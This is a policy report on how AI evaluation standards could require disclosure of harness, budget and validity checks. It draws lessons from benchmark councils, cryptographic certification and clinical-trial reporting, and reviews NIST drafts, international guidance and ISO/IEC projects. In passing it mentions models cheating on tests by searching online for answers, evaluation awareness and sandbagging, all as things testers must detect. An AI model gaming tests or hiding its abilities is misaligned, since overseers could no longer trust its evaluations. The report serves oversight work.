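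Certifying finished products has also been slow, and it has achieved less. An accredited laboratory tests each cryptographic module, and government staff then review the laboratory's report. In recent years, vendors have often waited more than a year for that review, and NIST introduced shorter-lived interim certificates to reduce the queue. Each certificate also covers only one version of a module. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between a certified module with the flaw and a fixed module without a certificate. AI developers change their models and harnesses more often than most vendors change a cryptographic module, so a similar scheme for AI could easily certify only systems that are no longer in use.

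Even the long review missed basic faults. In December 2013, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed that a bug had stopped the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator in its certified module from working at all. The module had passed the official tests because they did not run the generator the way a real program would.

A sound cryptographic method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, so it can be published in full, and Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published text to find the weakness. AI evaluators have to keep some tasks and attacks private, so fewer people can look for mistakes. The unexplained points still suggest an easy precaution for a default harness. The standards body should publish its reason for every fixed setting and let evaluators replace any setting they can show to be unsuitable.

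### Clinical trial results

In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden trials in which its antidepressant Paxil did badly in children. The case was one of several that drew attention to unpublished drug trials. In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public site, ClinicalTrials.gov, and normally to post summary results within a year of collecting the main data. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and let agencies withhold research grants.

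For years, most sponsors missed the deadline. Anderson and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that appeared to fall under the law and found that 13.4% had reported results within a year. A detailed regulation that took effect in January 2017 made it much clearer who had to report what. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) then checked 4,209 trials due under the clearer rules and found that 40.9% had reported results on time and 63.8% had reported them at all. The two studies covered different populations of trials, so they don't give an exact measure of progress, but compliance had evidently improved and then stalled from mid-2018.

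The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors that failed to post results, but it rarely enforced the law. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and by the end of 2024 it had issued only a handful and fined nobody. Few sponsors received even a preliminary letter from the FDA, but most that did posted the missing results, apparently because they saw that someone was checking.

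Government agencies also interpreted the duty narrowly. They exempted trials that finished before the new regulation took effect if the product was approved only later, until a federal court rejected that interpretation in 2020.

Registration is the part of this system most worth copying. Each trial is registered before it has results, so DeVito and colleagues could count the trials whose results were missing, and their group at Oxford runs a public website that lists overdue trials by sponsor. Hardly any evaluator of frontier AI registers a plan, so nobody can count the missing results there, and an evaluation that a developer decides not to publish leaves no public record.

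A one-year deadline would be too long for AI, because developers have usually replaced the model by then. But enforcement should be easier, because only a small number of well-funded companies develop frontier models, while thousands of organisations sponsor clinical trials, many of them university departments with no compliance staff. In the 2020 study, companies were considerably more likely than universities and hospitals to report on time.

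### Why some rules worked

The size of a penalty explains very little about compliance. Sponsors of clinical trials faced fines that could have reached millions of dollars and largely ignored them. The TPC's usual sanction was to strike a result from a list, and vendors took it seriously because the council used it and a struck result was useless in advertising. A drafter who cannot secure fines can still do much to encourage compliance with a public register of conforming evaluations and the power to remove entries.

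It mattered more whether someone outside the company could force an answer to an objection. A challenge at the TPC ends in a vote. Shumow and Ferguson had no such procedure, so NIST could leave a serious objection unresolved for six years. AI standards should therefore include a clause such as "Any person may challenge a published result by identifying the requirement it breaks. The standards body shall publish a decision within 60 days." The 60-day deadline is a guess, and the body would need power to dismiss frivolous complaints quickly.

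Outsiders also need details of the test or access to the product to challenge a result. Rivals could challenge TPC results because the disclosure reports included code and settings, and researchers could expose Volkswagen because they could test its cars on the road. The cars' certificates did not show how they behaved on the road, and the certificate for OpenSSL's module did not show that the generator ran. Both certification schemes checked products against a fixed test and had no routine for comparing that test with ordinary use.

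Auditors seem to have helped, but the evidence is thinner. Shanley, writing for the TPC, considers its auditing system very effective in preventing bad results from being published, though the TPC had an interest in saying so. The Intel case is consistent with that view, since SPEC had no auditors and published more than 2,600 affected results. But an auditor who only checked the configuration could also have missed the optimisation, because it was hidden in a compiler that vendors were allowed to use.

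### Who writes the rules

Standards bodies depend on people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for companies that the standard will affect. SPEC's CPU committee, for example, includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA (SPEC, 2026). Their competing interests limit how far any one company can shape the rules in its own favor, but they could still agree on a rule that suits them all.

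This happened to some extent at the TPC in 1990. Companies that sold database software and servers, but not terminals and networks, wanted a second benchmark that left those parts out. Opponents warned that it would produce artificially high scores at artificially low prices. The TPC published the benchmark anyway, as TPC-B. Its first result was three times as fast as the first TPC-A result, at about a sixth of the cost per unit of performance. The systems differed and a year had passed, so the omission explains only part of the gap. Users and analysts never accepted TPC-B the way they had accepted TPC-A.

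The NSA's influence on NIST was harder to see because the NSA had more expertise than NIST. Dual_EC_DRBG also entered an ISO standard, even though the ISO process had open participation and national votes. US policy calls for openness and balance in consensus standards, which make capture more difficult but do little when one participant understands the subject much better than the rest.

Frontier AI has the same imbalance. Developers know most about their own models, and only a few outside organisations have the staff to contradict them. A standards body could publish who proposed each clause and who objected. It could also pay independent evaluators to attend, since volunteers from small nonprofits cannot match a company's full-time standards team. Lane adds that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers. A national standard that required one country's testing software would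 be a trade barrier even if that was not the intent.

### Would an early standard freeze poor methods?

Evaluation methods for AI change every few months, and critics of early standards fear that a committee will lock in today's weak methods. Earlier standards give this fear some support. Europe based its CO₂ limits on an existing laboratory test and kept the test for years after the gap between laboratory and road emissions had become obvious. The current specification of TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A, dates from February 2010 (TPC, 2010).

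The usual reply is that standards can carry version numbers and change. They can, but at very different speeds:

| Weakness | Public by | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on benchmark specials in TPC-A | April 1993 | Ban adopted in September 1993 | 5 months |
| Vague rule on tuning in SPEC CPU 2017 | Early 2024 | Definition and tests in May 2026 | About 2 years |
| Unrealistic European laboratory test | 2012 | New test from September 2017 | About 5 years |
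| Suspect points in Dual_EC_DRBG | August 2007 | Advice against use in September 2013 | 6 years |
| Electric driving share of plug-in hybrids | 2020 | Correction due in 2027 | 7 years |

The fastest correction came from an organisation whose members were losing credibility because of the fault. The slowest has yet to take effect, and the carmakers that benefit from the fault are resisting it. A promise to revise a standard therefore means little without a date. The regulation does set a date for the plug-in hybrid correction, so it will happen unless carmakers persuade governments to cancel it.

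For AI, even two years would be too slow. A drafter can avoid this delay by separating duties from methods. The TPC kept the duty to publish a full disclosure report after it retired TPC-A, but changed the transactions and scoring rules with each new benchmark. The duties to state the claim, disclose the harness and budget, and report validity checks could likewise stay in the main text of an AI standard for years. The specific checks and statistical thresholds would go in an annex that expires: "The annex shall expire 12 months after publication unless the standards body renews or replaces it. After expiry, evaluators shall justify their own choice of methods." Evaluators would still have to meet the duties if the standards body was late in updating the annex.

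SPEC's rules show how to manage the change from one version to the next. Testers must follow the version in force on the day of the test, and a published notice sets a transition period for major changes. SPEC can also remove a benchmark or require a new test. Scores from different versions are hard to compare, as Europe found when it replaced its laboratory test. An AI evaluator could run a few older models under both versions to measure how much of a change in score comes from the new rules.

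Waiting for mature methods also has drawbacks. Between 1985 and 1988, the computer industry had a respectable benchmark but no body to enforce it, and vendors' claims became less reliable. TPC-A then standardised a workload that its designers already considered simplistic, and they approved a better one within three years. Lane expects that AI standards will often trail deployment anyway. The case for delay is strongest where a standard would require everyone to use one method, as with encryption, and where a hidden fault would be hard to remove later. It is much weaker for a duty to disclose, because a report that describes a poor method still helps readers recognise its flaws.

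## What United States federal texts ask for

US federal agencies have so far only recommended disclosure, although a duty to disclose could take effect before testing methods mature. The agencies publish guidance, run voluntary testing programmes, and make agreements with developers.

A small centre inside NIST does much of this work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called CAISSI since 2026. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as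 cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The centre's listed tasks give it no power to demand a model, a report or a fix. They include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Other countries may therefore be somewhat suspicious of the centre's technical advice, even when it is good.

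### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

The fullest federal text on testing is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026 on automated benchmarks, meaning tests that software can run and mark. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy AI and at outside evaluators. The draft groups its practices by stage:

1. **Objectives and benchmarks:** Evaluators define what they want to measure and choose tests that measure it.
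2. **Running the test:** They design the protocol, run it, keep track of the results and look for bugs.
3. **Analysis and reporting:** They estimate uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

The NIST draft gives sound guidance on defining what an evaluation claims to measure. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should specify the ability they are assessing and how they will use the result, and should document whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it.

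The draft also covers the harness and the budget, which many older checklists leave out. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating an agent's scaffolding, its limits on tokens, time and cost, and its stopping conditions as settings of the test. The Box Commons is a little-known group that wants independent bodies to certify AI agents, so it has no obvious reason to overpraise a draft that omits certification.

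Evaluators have to balance several aims when they choose those settings. The draft lists comparability between models, similarity to real use, cost control, and getting the best performance from the model. These aims can conflict. For example, a low token budget saves money and makes comparisons easier, but it can also make a dangerous ability look absent. Evaluators who follow the draft's first practice can resolve such conflicts by using their objective to decide which aim matters most, but nothing stops others from citing cost control to justify a weak test.

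On validity, the draft covers contamination, bugs in the test and cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. Smith reports that CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly consequential for this reason. The draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, which NIST AI 800-3 covers in more depth. It acknowledges that the usual analysis may not account for other influences on the score, such as prompt format.

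The weakness is in the verbs. Princeton University's comment quotes enough of the draft to show how little some passages would demand even of an evaluator who had promised to follow them:

| Passage in the draft | A thin report that would still pass | Wording that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" | One percentage for the whole test | "The evaluator shall report the result of every run of every task." |
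| High-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" | An average that hides a few dangerous successes | "A report that supports a safety decision shall also give the best result obtained." |
| Releasing transcripts, which the draft lists as an emerging practice | No transcripts released or kept | "The evaluator shall keep every transcript and open it to the assessor." |

An evaluator told to "consider" a step can comply by thinking about it, without taking it. The hypothetical cyber test report described earlier would fall well short of the draft's advice on documenting settings, but its developer would not have broken any requirement, because the draft is voluntary.

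The soft wording is partly deliberate. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging, and an agency that doesn't yet know has good reason not to write "shall". That explains the caution about publishing transcripts, which can expose private tasks, but not the caution about reporting the token budget, which an evaluator has to choose anyway and can state in one line.

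### What commenters wanted, and what happened next

Most published criticism of the draft concerns what it leaves out. Besides the reliability measures described earlier, the Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to say whether a result supports using an agent on its own or only under human supervision, since 90% accuracy may be enough for a supervised agent but far too low for an unsupervised one.

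The National Fair Housing Alliance used NIST's draft guidance to test whether language models steer home buyers by race, and described the exercise in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed. The Alliance found that the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and that a well-run test could still miss discrimination. Manual checks of the raw data caught invented answers and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The exercise also showed that if a language model marks the answers, nobody can repeat the test once the model's maker withdraws it.

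The alliance wants NIST to make tests for discrimination mandatory wherever civil rights law applies. This is unlikely to succeed, because a voluntary document cannot make anything mandatory. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) also says the agency has been assigned to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

The Box Commons raised the problem of using the draft for certification. A developer improving its own model can tolerate an ambiguous result, but a certifier needs a pass mark, an independent tester and a record of who handled the evidence. The group also noted that the draft doesn't advise when a change to the model or harness calls for a new test. Any contract that refers to the draft would have to include both the certification requirements and the rules for retesting.

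Comments closed on 31 March 2026. NIST said at the time that it did not plan to publish them, although it might have to release them on request. This is less open than the handling of comments NIST promised for its cryptographic standards after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. If a developer asked for weaker wording on harness disclosure, outsiders would learn of it only if the developer published its letter or someone obtained it.

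NIST has not announced a final version of the draft. In early December 2026, ten months after the draft came out, NIST's list of the centre's news included later documents but not a finished AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from July, already builds on the draft and links to the January text. OpenAI's playbook appeared two months after comments closed, so NIST would have to go beyond the comments it received on time to adopt the company's six items. It has good reason to do so, because those items are more specific about how to report validity checks.

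### Measuring uplift

In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, CAISSI asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, a draft about measuring uplift. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have the model. Automated benchmarks cannot measure it, and the usual method is an experiment that compares a group working with the model to a similar group working without it.

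Three choices in such an experiment deserve a clause each, and commenters still have time to ask for them.

Measured uplift depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Suppose 10% of people complete a laboratory planning task with only a search engine, and each of the next three models adds 6 percentage points. A developer that compares each new model with the previous one will report a small uplift of 6 points every time, but by the third model 28% of people succeed, almost three times the original rate. A useful clause would read: "The report shall state every tool available to the comparison group, including any AI model, and shall estimate uplift over a group without AI."

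Elicitation matters as much here as in a benchmark, but the participants do much of it. People who have never used an agent may get little from a strong one. Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. In OpenAI's 2024 study of biological uplift, which had 100 participants, the experts who received the model used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary product. A reader needs to know this to compare the two groups. The report should give the model version, the harness, the time allowed and the training that participants received.

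The last choice is the number of participants. Suppose 9 of 50 people succeed with a model and 5 of 50 without it, an uplift of 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to 21.5 points, so the data are compatible with a model that triples the success rate. As with benchmark scores, a claim of low uplift should have to hold at the least favourable end of the interval. Experiments with people are expensive, so many studies would be too small to meet this rule, but their results are inconclusive with or without it.

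### Custom tests and blind data

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a draft with a different purpose. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft gives organisations a method for building their own assessment of an AI system in actual use. An assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, and this time NIST said that it might release the comments.

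Corporate Compliance Insights describes the method's four stages. An organisation states its objectives, builds the measurements, applies them and then questions what the evidence means. The article warns compliance staff against trying to show that a system has "passed TEVV", because a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence.

That is good advice for a hospital choosing a transcription system. The method can't serve as a standard for frontier models, though, because an organisation that sets its own objectives and measurements can complete all four stages with a test that any dangerous model would pass. Someone drafting a standard could still borrow the last stage and require an evaluator to state what result would have changed its conclusion.

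In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is a voluntary testing programme rather than a document. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme tests models on data they could not have seen in advance, starting with large models that handle both images and text. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

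NIST has long experience with this approach. In its face recognition tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on images they have never had. Blind data work well against contamination through training, and an independent tester prevents the developer from publishing only its best run. But if a developer hosts the model on its own servers, it receives every test question. The data stay blind for the next round only if the developer agrees not to keep them or the tester runs the model elsewhere. Blind data also do not solve the harness problem, since a weak harness lowers scores on secret questions too.

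The centre's partnerships add test material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. A benchmark like this supplies tasks, but a document such as AI 800-2 still has to set out how to run them and what to report.

### The classified route

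The government also tests frontier models in ways that the public cannot inspect. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified cyber benchmarks, and the voluntary testing framework that followed in August 2026 is unpublished. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency has a key role in the programme. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

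Secrecy has advantages for a cyber test. Classified tasks are much less likely to end up in training data, and testers can use knowledge of real weaknesses that they could never publish. An intelligence agency can probably also build a stronger attack harness than most outside evaluators can.

But nobody outside can tell whether it has done so. If officials announce that a model poses an acceptable cyber risk, the public won't know whether the test allowed 10 million tokens or 100 million, or whether anyone searched the transcripts for cheating. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in the NSA's random number generator because NIST had published the method, but outside researchers can't check a classified benchmark for a broken scorer.

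The testers could still publish facts that would not help an attacker, such as the model version, the token budget and the number of failed runs, while keeping the tasks and attack methods secret. The government could let reviewers with security clearance examine the unpublished details of the harness and report publicly on whether it suited the claim.

Six developers are also party to the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the government. It is unclear whether the Accord commits them to any method of evaluation, let alone to publishing one. A promise to cooperate with tests is useful because testers need the models, but it would do little to inform readers of a test report unless it also covered disclosing the harness, the budget and the validity checks.

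The industry could also write and enforce its own rules through a self-regulatory organisation. The best-known American example is FINRA, which oversees securities brokers and can fine or expel its members. Those powers have force because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules. An AI body without both mandatory membership and government approval of its rules would depend on rivals challenging each other's results, as the Transaction Processing Performance Council does, and AI developers have less reason to make such challenges.

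### The five questions applied

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text or programme | Claim stated? | Harness and budget disclosed? | Validity checks reported? | Independent check? | Consequence of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended in part | No | None |
| SP 2400-801 (draft) | No duty, wording open to comment | No duty, wording open to comment | No duty, wording open to comment | No duty | None |
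| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | The organisation sets its own objectives | Left to the organisation | Final stage questions the evidence | No | None |
| AITE | NIST selects the subject areas | Depends on what NIST publishes with each score | Blind data guard against contamination | Yes, by NIST | None, as participation is voluntary |
| Order 14409 benchmarks and August framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Yes, by government | Not public |

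Nobody checks compliance with the documents that give the most useful advice on reporting, while the programmes with independent testers either leave open what they will disclose or keep it secret. If CAISI and the NSA applied the draft AI 800-2 to their own public reports, they would test it in practice, and the government would be in a better position to ask developers to do the same.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

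Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that the science of evaluation is still unsettled. NIST can revise a recommendation without the long procedure that a regulation needs, and evaluators can ignore a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, whereas a mistaken requirement would force everyone to run a bad test.

Voluntary cooperation may also produce better tests than a legal requirement. OpenAI gave American government testers versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less often, although no federal law required it to. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the statute listed and have lawyers attend every meeting. This is a serious concern for tests that measure the most a model can do, because the tester depends on the developer's knowledge of the model.

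NIST's guidelines have been slow to reach final form. AI 800-2 has remained a draft through several generations of frontier models. An older guideline, on managing the risk of misuse, reached its second draft in January 2025. Neither guideline appears in final form on the centre's news list.

Voluntary rules also bring disclosure first from the companies that least need a rule, because a developer with a careful evaluation loses little by describing it. A developer with a weak evaluation has a reason to stay silent, and readers cannot tell whether it is hiding a weakness or just wants privacy. Cooperation can also end when a test becomes inconvenient or a new administration changes the centre's priorities.

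These arguments apply to different parts of a standard. The case for guidance is good where experts still disagree, for example about how to detect sandbagging or whom to recruit for an uplift study. But a developer can state which harness it used without settling any scientific question. A legal duty to disclose would also leave companies free to cooperate more closely than the law required.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

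The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The VET AI Act, proposed in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for people who audit AI systems.

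Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also supports a federal law for frontier developers, which he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

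David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already employs people who run such tests and a smaller rival would have to hire some. A company that helps write the rules can also steer them towards methods it has mastered.

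Sacks's objection is stronger against some clauses than others. Filling in ten fields about a test takes a frontier developer almost no effort, and a law can exempt small companies. The waiting period would first bind the developer with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. A government power to block training is more open to abuse, because officials would have to use their judgement and established companies would have the best access to them. The objection is therefore a good reason to write narrow, checkable duties and to publish who asked for each one. It is stronger against a self-regulatory organisation, because the companies would write the rules themselves.

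Amodei's plan would address the last two of the five questions, on independent checks and consequences. It would still need rules for what a test report must contain. Without them, an evaluator inside the company could certify a test run in a bare harness. AI 800-2 is the obvious starting point, but it would not be enough for Congress to order developers to follow it, because a legal duty to "consider reporting" would still be easy to meet.

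### How guidance could become an obligation

Procurement is the quickest route because the government can set terms for what it buys without a new law. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through the USAi platform. NIST's tasks also include publishing guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations.

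In Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, the Trump administration directed agencies to include its "Unbiased AI Principles" in their contracts for language models and to charge vendors the cost of removing a model that violates the principles. An order on evaluation could also use contracts. A clause might read: "For each evaluation result submitted to the agency, the contractor shall disclose the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of failed runs and the validity checks performed. The agency may repeat any test and may reject an offer that omits these facts."

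A contractor that knowingly made a false report under such a clause could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in a case about its compliance with NIST's security publication SP 800-171. The company had reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the reported figure for almost a year. The case depended on a contract that made the publication binding and on a score that the company had to report and someone else could recalculate.

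Guidance can also become a consensus standard. In its "zero drafts" pilot project, NIST collects comments on a text and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. One of the first two drafts covers testing and evaluation. The standards body will probably change it, but under Circular A-119 agencies would normally have to prefer the finished standard to one of their own. A drafter who wants harness disclosure in federal contracts could start by getting it into the zero draft.

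Companies can also bind themselves through their public claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements, and has brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary data-protection scheme. A developer that advertised its compliance with AI 800-2 would face a similar risk, though the document's use of the word "consider" would give it an easy defence. Insurers may also add pressure. According to The Box Commons, some already use evaluation results to price liability cover for companies that operate AI, and an insurer can refuse a discount to a client that won't describe its tests.

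Purchasing terms apply to the product the government buys, with its safeguards on, and a developer can decline the sale. Insurance and advertising rules also mostly concern products. None of these routes covers a stronger model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, so disclosure about such models would need a statute or an agreement written for that purpose.

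## What international guidance and ISO/IEC standards ask for

Nine countries and the European Union have agreed on written advice about testing AI models, and ISO and IEC are developing consensus standards on the same subject. The advice is free to read, but it is not binding and does not cover agents. The standards could become part of contracts and laws, but most of them are unfinished and outsiders cannot read the drafts.

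### The Network's best practice document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document. The network's members are government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing benchmarks that software can score.

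Evaluators should first decide why they are running the test, then define the ability they want to measure and consider whether the benchmark measures it. To support construct validity, they should justify the choice of tasks, compare the benchmark with others for similar abilities and discuss its limits. The document also warns that automating the marking can push evaluators towards abilities that software can easily mark. They should therefore compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

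Evaluators should record every elicitation setting they tried, including those they rejected, and why. They should also record which company served the model, because one provider may allow less text or run the model at lower numerical precision than another. If they tried to bypass the safeguards, they should record the methods and effects.

The advice on tracking would help an auditor. Evaluators should keep the full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and tag each run as debugging, development or final. If the software writes the tag when a run starts, an evaluator can't later relabel a disappointing final run as debugging or development.

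The section on debugging covers cheating, refusals, evaluation awareness and models that a provider serves in a degraded state. To catch degraded models, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This check is sensible, but it would miss a weak set-up that happens to reproduce a developer's low score.

This advice is mostly about what evaluators should record rather than what they should publish. The only things the document explicitly asks them to report are the objective, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty of the results and any evaluation awareness that the model put into words. Suppose a testing firm reports that it tested a model's knowledge of chemistry and that the model scored 72%, give or take 4 points, at high reasoning effort, with no sign of evaluation awareness. The firm has followed the advice on reporting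 even if its private logs show that the model refused 15% of the questions.

The glossary calls it best practice to register a plan in advance (preregistration), but none of the steps in the main text includes this.

### What the document leaves out

The Network excludes tests of agents and safeguards, assessments that need expert judgement, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It starts with automated benchmarks because new evaluators will probably run those first, which is a fair reason. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, and for the rest it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2 and the work of Rabanser and colleagues on reliability.

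Even so, the document omits tests of agents, where the harness matters most. A larger budget barely changed scores on HealthBench, where models only answer questions, but it made a large difference in AISI's simulated cyberattack. A change of harness also made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. An evaluator can therefore follow the Network's advice closely and learn little about how to avoid the largest errors in testing frontier models. NIST's draft covers agents but is unfinished. The Network's members could have asked evaluators of agents to state the harness and budget without recommending particular ones.

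The document recommends confidence intervals but does not explain when an interval is too wide to support a claim. A developer could therefore report an interval and still describe the model as below a safety threshold that lies inside it.

### What members left open

The document grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" at that time and made the UK their coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement from the meeting, some of which go further on disclosure than the July document. Evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results, and should describe the elicitation used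 in each evaluation separately. The list also mentions realistic scaffolding as a way to strengthen external validity.

Five questions remained open:

1. Does every evaluation need a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
2. What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are short?
3. What information should they share?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
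5. How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models?

The question about templates is the most important one for a drafter. The members agreed that templates work, but evaluators who can adapt a template freely can delete any field where the answer would embarrass them.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how three members had published their own answers to some of these questions by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Canada wrote about sharing information. Singapore covered testing whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and choose measures that reflect how a system reached its result. France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with limited resources to establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests to see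 whether there is a signal worth pursuing.

INESIA's first step is excellent, but the second is risky for frontier models. A light test in a bare harness is the most likely to miss a dangerous ability, so finding no signal would be a poor reason to stop testing. A standard could allow light tests to trigger further work but not to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

The three posts are the views of individual members, not agreed texts. The Network plans further best practices, particularly for agents, so the main gap in the July document may soon be filled.

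### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The subcommittee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. Its members are national standards bodies. In October 2023, it had 37 participating members, who are expected to vote, and 23 observers, according to Diab (2023), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*. A project normally goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal:** A member proposes a project and the others vote on it. In a list of new projects from August 2026, ISO (2026) allows about 12 weeks for most of these votes.
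2. **Drafting:** Experts nominated by the members write a working draft.
3. **Committee:** The members comment on the draft and may vote on it, and the experts revise it.
4. **Approval:** The members vote on the final draft. A technical specification needs two-thirds of the participating members who vote.
5. **Publication:** ISO and IEC publish the text, usually for sale.

A full international standard also goes through an enquiry, when national bodies often invite public comments. SC 42's testing documents skip the enquiry because they are technical specifications, which are meant for subjects that are still developing. This saves time but removes outsiders' best opportunity to read a draft and object.

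The process is still slow. One project, an overview of AI testing, was registered in February 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2024), nine months before the release of ChatGPT. The committee ballot opened in December 2024, the final vote ran from June to August 2025, and publication followed in November 2025. The project took 45 months, including 34 of drafting. SC 42 has also become more realistic about its schedules. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, records projects that moved from 18- or 24-month schedules to 36-month ones.

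### The ISO/IEC projects on AI testing

The main series is ISO/IEC 42119. Four of its parts bear on evaluation:

| Part | Subject | Latest known status | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 | Abstract, contents list and introduction |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, still unpublished in August 2026 | Scope |
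| 7 | Red teaming (simulated attacks) | In drafting since April 2025 | Scope |
| 8 | Systems that use generative AI to answer text prompts | Working draft, June 2026 | Scope and the original proposal |

**Part 2** applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. ISO (2025) sells the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. According to the abstract, it contains requirements and guidance, and testers choose their methods based on the risks they have identified. The free preview from ISO/IEC (2025) shows sections on data quality, tests of AI models and measures of test coverage. None of the headings mentions agents, budgets or contamination, although the text under them may.

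The preview does show a possible place for harness disclosure. Part 2 explains how to use the documentation templates in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, which already include one for the test environment. An agent's harness fits there, so a later edition could add fields for tools, memory, retries and budget without creating a new kind of report.

**Part 3** stalled at the last stage. ISO/IEC sent the final draft back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a second one in February 2026. The document covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, but offers only "guidance on processes".

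**Part 7** is meant to give guidance on planning attacks, carrying them out and reporting the findings. That could fill the gap the Network left on safeguards. The scope leaves unclear whether testers will have to state what kind of attacker they assumed or the budget for the attack.

Part 8 comes closest to frontier evaluation. Its scope includes requirements as well as guidance, so it could require disclosure, and it covers the interpretation of results and "best practices for documentation". Its purpose is to make assessments consistent, reproducible and comparable, according to the British standards body's page on the proposal (BSI, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*).

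The same proposal limits Part 8 to systems that take in text and produce text, which seems to exclude an agent's actions through tools. It also rules out specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. A required number would become outdated, but Part 8 could still require evaluators to disclose how many prompts they used.

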